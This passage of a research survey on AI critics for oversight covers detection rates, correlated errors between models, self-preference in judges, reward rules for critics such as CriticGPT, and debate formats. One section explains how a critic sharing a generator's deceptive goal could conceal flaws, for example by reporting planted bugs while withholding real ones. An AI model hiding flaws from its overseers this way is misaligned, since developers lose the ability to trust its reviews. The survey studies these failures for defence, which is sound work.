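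How researchers ask for the critique also makes a large difference. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini's score for finding the first error rose from 52.5% to 66.1% when Gemini labelled every step and the researchers took the first step it marked wrong as its answer. More reasoning time raised the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling steps from 61 to 75 on a stricter scale that penalises lopsided verdicts. Taking a majority vote over many quick attempts barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) improved smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% by combining several specialised prompts, which was enough for Qwen3.5-35B to judge olympiad proofs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

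A detection rate depends on the prompt and time budget as well as the model. This gives an equally capable critic one practical advantage, because a developer can let it spend longer on a finished answer than the generator spent on any single step, and can question the critic more closely.

### Tasks with an independent answer key

Counting the flaws a critic misses requires someone else to know where they are, and the tasks above differ a good deal in this respect.

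| Task | Source of the answer key | What the key covers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | The writer's note of the planted flaw | Misleading summaries only; none for the model's own |
| Addition, alphabetical sorting, logical formulas, reading comprehension (Saunders and colleagues) | Programs and stored answers | Each answer and each critique |
| Sudoku, logical formulas, matrix multiplication, mathematics, general knowledge and science questions (Lu and colleagues) | Rules and stored answers | The answer, not the reasoning |
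| Olympiad solutions (*Hard2Verify*) | Mathematicians who had the official solutions | Every step |
| Medicine, science, programming, law and other fields (Recchia and colleagues) | Expert annotations | The verdict and, for most sets, the error |
| Structural engineering (*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*) | Two independent methods of calculation | The answer and whether the problem is possible |

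If an answer key gives only final answers, a solution that reaches the right number through an invalid step counts as correct, and a critic that rightly objects to the step appears to have made a mistake.

The gain from checking also depends on the type of task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on logical puzzles and school mathematics than on questions of fact, where confirming an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Most precise measurements therefore come from fields that are favourable to critics, or from fields where a developer could use the answer key itself as the training reward. Critics are most needed for work that has no answer key, such as a research plan.

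*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gave its judges a reference solution and found that the best cheap open-weight models were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at deciding whether a proof should pass. Earlier work had found cheap judges about 10% less accurate than frontier ones. The paper's explanation is that a judge with a reference solution has less to work out for itself, so scores obtained this way are weak evidence of how well a critic would do without one.

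A model's own tests cannot replace the answer key either. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 programs that coding agents had finished and submitted but that failed an independent benchmark for engineering simulation. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an error or an unvalidated assumption.

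## Errors that the critic shares with the generator

How often a critic finds flaws in general matters less than how often it finds the flaws its own generator makes. For any kind of flaw,

chance that it passes = chance that the generator makes it × chance that the critic misses it, given that the generator made it.

The critic's miss rate on a standard set of flaws, such as planted ones, can be used for the last term only if the critic's weak spots are unrelated to the generator's. In the invented example below, one model plays both roles, and on any given question it is as likely to miss a flaw as to make one.

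| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Generator answers wrongly | 5% (40) | 80% (160) | 20% (200) |
| Critic misses a planted flaw | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 2 | 128 | 130 |

If a generator gets 20% of 1,000 answers wrong, and a test with one planted flaw per answer puts the critic's miss rate at 20% too, multiplying the two averages predicts that 4% of answers, or 40, will be wrong and still pass. In this example the actual number is 130, or 13%, because the generator makes most of its mistakes on the questions where the critic is weakest. The 9-point gap is the covariance of the two rates across questions, so multiplying the averages is accurate only when the rates are uncorrelated.

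The overlap can be smaller than this. In *Broken by Default* (2026), the formal solver Z3 proved that certain pieces of model-written code were vulnerable to attack, and each model then reviewed its own code for security problems. The models identified 70 of 89 vulnerable pieces, so they knew about most of these weaknesses and had failed to apply that knowledge while writing. But the request told them what kind of flaw to look for, and every piece had one, so a model that called every piece vulnerable would have scored 100%.

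### Why two models miss the same things

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so an error or omission in that text can leave them with the same gap. Developers also use similar methods to turn these models into assistants, which may teach them the same habits. A model may also judge text less strictly when it resembles its own. A critic with the generator's weights has all of the generator's gaps and habits. When the critic and generator are separate models, researchers can measure how much their errors overlap but have more trouble establishing why.

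*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

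Pairs of models from the same developer agreed more often, but accuracy could matter more. On Helm, sharing a developer added 2.2 percentage points of agreement. In the same regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore share more mistakes than two weak models from the same company. Mistakes in the answer key could inflate these figures, because two models that both gave the true answer would appear to share an error.

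Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more refined measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly and are certain of every answer. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ¼ = 0.65. If they agree on 86% of questions, κ is (0.86 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.6. A κ of zero would mean they agreed no more often than their accuracy implies.

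Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since more accurate models both resemble the judges more and deserve higher grades. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B graded 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

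Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that common training methods are one cause. The researchers do not claim to have shown that similarity causes lenient grading. Testing that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do. Their similarity measure uses multiple-choice answers, whereas a critic usually reads an argument or a program.

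Shared gaps can lead a critic to miss flaws because critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this habit in the written reasoning of models checking solutions. When these models wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39.1% of the time. A critic that makes a different mistake from the generator will still object to the generator's answer, though for the wrong reason, but one that makes the same mistake will approve it. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they graded models against another model's answers. This grading counted shared errors as correct, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the answers.

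### Does a model favour its own text?

Many studies report that models acting as judges prefer their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that connects this self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model, and so does the writing of closely related models.

A judge could also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, re-ran four earlier studies with a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competing one and measured how strongly the judge favoured its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how strongly the judge favoured that one. They counted only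 the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

On average, 89.6% of the apparent bias disappeared, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. A real effect remained in some models, particularly larger ones. On general knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65.4% probability of being the better answer, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.3 points.

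This distinction affects the choice of critic. If a critic's leniency towards its own text were the main problem, presenting that text as somebody else's might solve it, as it did for many of the errors that Tsui inserted. But a critic that cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may approve the wrong one whoever wrote it.

The newest study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), finds self-preference in every model it tested on medical answers. It compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it, so a model is not counted as biased for preferring its own answer when the others also rate it highly. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, which suggests that hiding the author's identity would offer little protection. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias. But a model that has learned a medical error would rank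 its own answer higher than better-informed judges would, even without self-preference. The comparison therefore measures errors shared by generator and critic as well as self-preference, and both weaken critique assistance.

### What training does to a partial overlap

A critic that shares only some of the generator's blind spots can look useful at first but become much less useful during training. Suppose that half of the generator's flaws are of type A, which the critic catches 80% of the time, and half are of type B, which it catches 10% of the time. Training then reinforces flaws in proportion to how often the critic misses them, which is 20% of the time for type A and 90% for type B.

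| | Type A, share of flaws | Type B, share of flaws | Flaws the critic catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| After one round | 18% | 82% | 23% |
| After two rounds | 5% | 95% | 13% |
| After three rounds | 1% | 99% | 11% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of type A to type B flaws by 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. The critic does not change, but its catch rate falls towards 10%, which is its rate on type B flaws, the ones it is worst at finding. A developer who measured a 45% catch rate before training and relied on it would soon greatly overestimate the share of flaws the critic catches.

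The table tracks the mix of flaws, not their number, which may well fall as the generator learns to answer more questions correctly. Real training is also messier, since a generator may produce new kinds of flaw by chance. But the example shows why a critic's average catch rate is a poor predictor of its later performance. That performance is limited by the critic's worst catch rate on any kind of flaw that the generator can produce repeatedly.

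### How fixed evaluators age

Evaluators can do worse as generators improve, even when nobody trains a generator against them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided nine generators into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%. They used three base models and three training methods to train judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same generator. All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers did worse on the stronger group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

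Those losses are modest, but the generators were only months apart and had no incentive to fool the judges. Zhou and colleagues found a much steeper decline when they looked only at wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B belongs to the checker's own family, so shared blind spots may explain part of the drop. But nearly every checker they tested missed more errors as the generators grew stronger, in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in plain language.

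This seems to be because weaker models make more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Wen and colleagues' human raters had the same difficulty with consistent arguments.

A stronger checker did not fix this. With strong generators, GPT-4o was little better at checking answers than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Discarding the answers that either one rejected raised the accuracy of the rest by at most about ten points.

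### A critic from another family

The obvious remedy is a critic that makes different mistakes from the generator. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most when the two models came from different families. They also measured how similar two models' solutions were in content. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the critic accepted, even when the models came from different families. Training models to reason also made them better at checking other families' work.

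Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer helps catch 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh session of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each reviewing alone, did about equally well but found partly different errors. Together, one review by each model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

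The combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the apparent benefit of diversity may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The records of Claude's reviews also lack raw model output, and Song had to discard one run of uncertain origin. Because the errors were planted, the experiment did not test reviewers on Claude's natural mistakes, where a different model should help most.

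How much a review adds also depends on how carefully the generator has already checked its work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each review their own code. GPT-5.5 could still catch some of its own errors, but Claude's review added little. The paper suggests that Claude had already done most of the checking on its first attempt, which took 86 seconds per task, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5.

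Choosing a critic from a different company does not guarantee that its errors will differ from the generator's. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Gaps that most developers' models have in common would remain whichever company the critic came from, and if the trend that Goel and colleagues found continues, these gaps will account for a growing share of the remaining errors.

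### Several critics

A flaw gets past a group of critics only if all of them miss it, so adding critics should quickly reduce the number of missed flaws if their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Each model was wrong on about a third of the 1,000 items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

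Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of independent votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

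Other groups of judges give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. The errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, which suggests that using a different model as a second critic helps more than retraining the same one.

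Extra critics can still be useful, because these figures mostly describe majority votes, whereas critique assistance can show the judge every objection. The share of items that no judge got right fell from about a third with one of Kohli's judges to 5% with all nine. More critics also raise more false objections, which the judge then has to sort out. Some of the shared errors may also reflect unclear sentences, since people disagreed about many of them, but Kohli estimates that this kind of difficulty explains only a small part of the lost accuracy.

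In the illustration of types A and B, a second critic that caught 60% of type B flaws, independently of the first, would raise the share of type B flaws caught from 10% to 64%. A second critic that caught only the same tenth as the first would add nothing. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models this by separating flaws in a blind spot common to all the checkers from flaws that each check has some chance of finding. In this model, flaws in the common blind spot survive however many checkers there are.

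### Running code and consulting sources

Tools can reveal flaws that rereading would not, because the result of running a program does not depend on what the critic believes about it. In *Broken by Default*, a solver had already proved the existence of all 19 vulnerabilities that the models overlooked in their own code.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) had Claude 5.5 models review software patches that looked right but were wrong. Of the 232 rejections, 216 included an input with its output, or a command with its result, which a judge can repeat without trusting the critic. These counts do not show how many defects the reviewers would have found without running anything. In 163 reviews, the reviewer named a specific concern about how the code worked but still passed the patch, and in another 106 it passed the patch without raising any concern.

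A tool also checks only what the critic uses it to check. If the critic writes its own tests, they may rest on the same misunderstanding as the program, as happened with more than a quarter of the failed engineering programs described earlier. A formal solver avoids this for the properties it checks, but someone has to choose those properties and state them correctly.

Some flaws can be recognized only with information from outside the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used bugs that violate a professional convention, such as dividing a yearly insurance premium by 365 even in leap years. The code runs without errors, and nothing in it shows what the industry expects. Four models from three families reviewed five such bugs without a specification, and detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the field and the model family. In at least one case, the reviewer raised a plausible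 concern unrelated to the bug, which could mislead a judge into thinking the check had worked.

Giving the critic the relevant rules should help with bugs like these, and a reliable source can supply facts that both models lack. The critic can still miss errors when nobody has written the rule down, the source is wrong, or it has no reason to look anything up.

### Retraining the critic

Retraining deals most directly with ageing. When Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from the stronger generators instead of the weaker ones, accuracy on the stronger answers rose in all nine cases, by between 0.3 and 7.6 points. The new judges lost little accuracy on older answers, and some improved. Continuing to train the old judge on newer answers takes fewer resources. For two of the three base models, this came within a point of a judge trained only on the new answers, and for the third within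 about three.

Nearly all the judges did worse on questions that were not in their training data than on new answers to familiar questions, by up to 10.2 points. A critic retrained on past tasks may therefore still do poorly on new ones, which is a problem if the generator is moving on to harder work.

Retraining also requires knowing which answers are wrong. Singh and colleagues had an answer key, but without one, labels from a copy of the generator will omit the flaws the critic needs to learn about. Labels from a different model may be better. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more when the two were less alike, although this relationship was much weaker after they controlled for differences in accuracy.

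A single round of retraining also does not end the process described in the illustration. If the retrained critic learns to catch type B flaws, the generator's training will start to favour whichever flaws the critic now catches least often, so the critic has to keep learning as the generator changes. Co-training retrains the critic continuously, but it can only teach the critic to report flaws that the judge can recognise once someone points them out.

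## What the critic is rewarded for

A critic that notices a flaw will learn to report it only if reporting it earns more reward than the alternatives. Let r be the share of the judge's votes that accept the generator's answer. In an invented example, r for a correct answer is 90% if the critic reports no flaw and 60% after a spurious critique. For a flawed answer, r is 70% if the critic reports no flaw and 30% if it names the flaw. The table gives the critic's reward under four rules. Under the last rule, raters who cannot fully check a critique score its helpfulness from 0 to 1.

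| Critic's reward | Correct answer, no objection | Correct answer, spurious objection | Flawed answer, no objection | Flawed answer, true objection | What the rule pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, the same as the generator | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Silence |
| 1 − r | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Constant objection |
| 1 if the critic's verdict matches the true label, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Accuracy |
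| Raters' helpfulness score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Plausibility |

A critic that shares r does best by approving everything. A developer is unlikely to choose this reward rule on purpose, but a critic with its own stake in getting the answer accepted has the same incentive.

Under 1 − r, the critic always gets a higher reward for objecting in this example, because even a spurious critique loses the generator some votes. That would change only if the judge responded differently to critiques. For example, if a weak objection made the judge more confident in a correct answer, raising r from 0.9 to 0.95, the critic would get 0.05 for objecting and 0.1 for staying silent.

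Rewarding the critic according to the true label removes its incentive to mislead, but somebody has to know the label. It also matters whether the reward depends on the critic's verdict or the judge's. Kenton and colleagues tried both in 2026, keeping the generator fixed and training only the critic, which could attack or support each solution. When they rewarded the critic for reaching the correct verdict itself, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, its reward rose only slowly. They conclude that the model could already tell the solutions apart, and suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or that the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely.

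Raters can score the helpfulness of any critique, even without an answer key, but they can only reward objections they believe. They may score a true objection they cannot follow lower than a false one that sounds right.

### CriticGPT, a critic trained on raters' rankings

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used the helpfulness rule to train CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for Python code. CriticGPT started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint as the versions of ChatGPT in the study, so it is a fair example of a critic about as capable as the generator.

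To make most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, a function that should return several separate lists returns several references to a single list, so editing one changes them all. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.

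The same contractor then compared four critiques of the sabotaged code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique on whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it included nitpicks or made-up problems, and how good it was overall. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall rankings and trained the critic against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

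CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, who took about 50 minutes per example and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge or how hard the bugs were. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally and an earlier rater had caught.

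The models also invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high. Critiques that caught bugs were also more likely to raise false alarms, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to do both.

Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious. It made fewer false claims, but on natural bugs it could be less thorough than ChatGPT, which had received more training. The researchers therefore added a search when sampling critiques. For each program they generated 28 candidates and chose the one with the highest value of

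reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 0.4 and criticises five. With λ at 0.1, the first ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. Raising λ to 0.3 puts the second ahead, with 1.9 against 1.6. A developer can therefore change λ to make the critic criticise more or fewer passages without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best generator, because finding out would have required a separate round of RLHF for each setting.

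### People and the critic together

In another part of the study, contractors wrote their reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. These joint reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those by people alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than unaided people's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false objections.

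OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, states that people with CriticGPT's help outperform those without it 60% of the time. That figure is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted review. It does not measure how often the assisted reviewers correctly judged whether the code worked.

When McAleese and colleagues measured correct verdicts, the critic did not help significantly. They showed contractors two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. An early critic model the size of GPT-4, used without the search, wrote one critique of each solution. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing time, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution. This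 result is a reason to be cautious about the preference figures, since a critique can look useful without leading the judge to the right answer.

The critic found problems outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic objected to an answer, they showed its critique to a contractor. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. However, the 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, and the contractors had just read an objection that might have persuaded them.

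### What a planted bug can teach a critic

Raters who are told about a planted bug know at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Contractors who compared the same critiques agreed with each other more often when they had a description of the bug. In automated tests with GPT-4 as the rater, critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

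The description doesn't show whether the critic's other claims are true, or whether ChatGPT made a second mistake in the same program. Most training examples contained a bug, so the critic had little practice at recognising correct code.

Planted bugs also differ from natural ones. Those in the study were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural bugs, which a rater had already caught. CriticGPT learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so training on planted flaws can itself create blind spots.

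Neither set represents flaws that a generator has learned to get past its raters. A contractor makes a small change to otherwise readable code, whereas the programs that misled Wen and colleagues' raters were hard to follow throughout. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines. Requiring planted bugs to be ones the critic sometimes misses imitates the selection in training, but only among bugs that a contractor thought of.

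McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs instead, and *SPC* (2025) does something similar in mathematics. It trains a small model to turn a correct step in a solution into a wrong one. Another model, the solver, then tries to finish the problem from each version. The critic trains on the pair if at least 75% of attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one. This check requires only the final answer, so no person has to recognise the error. But it discards any error from which the solver sometimes recovers, and those may include the errors that are easiest to overlook.

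In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025), one model writes errors while another learns to diagnose them. Five other models found these errors harder to correct than errors from a model trained by reinforcement learning without an opponent. Training against the harder errors also improved the second model's diagnoses. These errors probably resemble a persuasive generator's errors more than a contractor's edits do, though a model that plants an error on request still differs from one that errs unknowingly.

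### Critics trained on checkable outcomes

Many methods from 2025 and 2026 replace the raters' opinion with a result that a program, an answer key or an expert's annotation can confirm. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge the work of coding agents. The model receives +1 if its verdict matches the unit test results and −1 otherwise, so a false objection receives the same penalty as a missed failure. But a critic can earn much of this reward without checking anything. If 80% of the work is correct, a critic that approves everything earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains models to check whether images match their descriptions, also warns that a model can score well on verdicts alone by guessing or following superficial patterns.

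*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out that a critic checking a flawed proof can earn full reward by predicting the correct score while describing errors that aren't there. To prevent this, it uses a second model to check whether the stated errors exist and justify the score, and counts that assessment towards the critic's reward. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar model to reward the critic for agreeing with an expert's assessment of the proof.

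*AdvancedMathBench* then has the trained critic check each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight checks. The complete system beat GPT-5.5 on a held-out set of proofs, but such a strict rule can reject many correct proofs. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs, independently of the others, eight checks would reject 34% of them. In practice, repeated checks by one model share some errors, so they reject fewer correct proofs than independent checks would, but they also catch fewer flawed ones.

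Labels for individual steps can also come from sampling. *DeepCritic* (2025) has a model finish a solution many times from each step. It marks a step as the first error if every attempt from that step or any later one fails, while more than half of the attempts from each earlier step succeed. It labels a solution error-free only if the final answer is correct and more than half of the attempts from every step succeed. The critic therefore also trains on solutions to which it should not object, and requiring both conditions lowers the risk that these solutions contain a faulty step.

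Other methods reward the critic for how its comments change the answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the generator revises a program after reading the critique, and a sandbox tests the revision. Reporting a nonexistent bug is unlikely to fix a failing program, but it can lead the generator to break a working one, and the reward has to account for that.

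*Critique-RL* (2025) found it difficult to train a critic to correct wrong answers without spoiling correct ones. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was correct, or how much it improved on the first, the critic became too conservative. It spoiled fewer correct answers but left many wrong ones uncorrected. An extra reward for correcting wrong answers made the critic too aggressive, and it was more likely to make the generator abandon a correct answer.

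*RefCritic* (2025) combines two rewards, one for an accurate verdict and one for a useful revision. *ReCrit* (2026) scores the four combinations of right and wrong solutions before and after criticism. It gives the largest reward when a wrong solution becomes right and the largest penalty when a right solution becomes wrong. The penalty for a solution that stays wrong is small, because a heavier one could teach the model to revise blindly.

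A correct revision does not prove that the critique was sound, since the generator may have found the mistake by itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which uses a weaker model's critiques to train a stronger one, therefore keeps a critique only if it is relevant, useful as guidance, and followed by a correct revision. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses a looser standard, rewarding a critic by the share of revised answers preferred to the original. A critic can therefore get as much reward for making an answer more appealing as for making it more accurate.

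A developer with an answer key could use it to reward the generator directly. The reason to train a critic on it is that the critic's skill might carry over to tasks without a key. *RefCritic* provides some evidence for this. It learned to locate the wrong step in a solution without step labels in its training data, and it also improved results on benchmarks outside its training distribution. But those benchmarks still had known answers, and the generators had not trained against the critic.

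### Putting a price on false objections

OpenAI's later code reviewer weighs false objections against the bugs it could prevent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they trained it as part of Codex, the company's coding agent. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

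It follows that a comment is worth making only if its chance of being correct is above

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose checking a comment takes 1 unit of effort and a false alarm wastes another 3. If catching a bug would save 20 units, the reviewer should mention it when more than 17% sure it is real. If catching it would save only 2 units, the reviewer should be more than 80% sure.

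Trębacz and colleagues accept that their deployed reviewer will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. They tolerate more false alarms in the automated checks that reward a generator during training, where they want to catch as many mistakes as possible. They also warn against using one verifier for both purposes, since a generator that learns to satisfy it might write overly cautious or stylised code that makes later review harder.

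### When a critic has a reason to stay silent

A critic that shares the goal behind a generator's deceit has a reason to hide the flaw in the generator's answer. It could report that it found no serious problem, which is what an honest critic that missed the flaw would also report. Or it could describe the real flaw so badly that the judge dismisses it. Honest critics also sometimes detect a flaw without being able to state it, so a weak critique doesn't prove concealment, even when the critic privately rates the answer as poor.

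Developers can use planted flaws to detect a critic that generally holds back. If it reports 40 of 100 planted bugs and a similarly capable critic reports 70, developers have a reason to investigate, though the first critic may be worse at finding that kind of bug. Rewarding the critic for every planted bug it reports may also teach it to report more.

Rewarding the critic for finding planted flaws fails if it can tell them from the generator's own. A contractor's edit may stand out from the surrounding code, and a critic that recognised such edits could report the planted bugs, conceal the rest, and get the same score as an honest critic. Bugs planted by the generator would be harder to tell apart, but the generator would still have written them on request and had no reason to hide them.

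OpenAI faces a version of this problem because it uses the same underlying model to write code in Codex and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but say they have no clean, direct way to measure this. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to a code change, which was 46% of the time for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people. They take the similarity as a sign that oversight has not meaningfully weakened.

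This comparison counts only the comments that the reviewer made, so its rate could stay the same if it commented usefully on minor bugs and withheld serious ones. In a separate test on known problems, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex's code. Concealment, shared blind spots or harder bugs could explain the difference. An earlier OpenAI reviewer had reported all the known problems and people had confirmed them, so the test could not include a bug that the earlier reviewer had also withheld.

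## How judges use a critique, and what a reply from the other side adds

A critic that finds and reports a flaw still has to change the judge's verdict. Elasky and colleagues studied this last step using off-the-shelf models, without training them to debate.

In each test, a strong model answered a question and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The questions were 976 programming contest problems, with solutions graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and then has to produce a new grid exactly. The strong model also acted as the critic, saying whether it agreed with the answer and why. The judge assessed the answers in four formats.

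| Format | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | The answer |
| Consultancy | The answer and the generator's speeches defending it |
| One critique | The answer and the critic's verdict with its reasons |
| Full debate | The answer, the critique and two further rounds in which both sides speak |

The third format is critique assistance, which the researchers call "opening-only debate". They reused the same answers across formats where possible, so differences in the verdicts should come from what the judge read.

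They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives correct and wrong answers equal weight even when one kind is much rarer. For each kind, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and recall is the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. In the invented example from the first section, where accuracy barely moved, macro-F1 would rise from 0.66 to 0.74.

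For three of the five pairs of models, macro-F1 was 14 to 16 points higher after debate than after consultancy, although one of these gains fell to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt. They found no effect for the other two pairs, and the samples were large enough to show that a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points was unlikely.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added about 740 hard maths problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight combinations of models and tasks.

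| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
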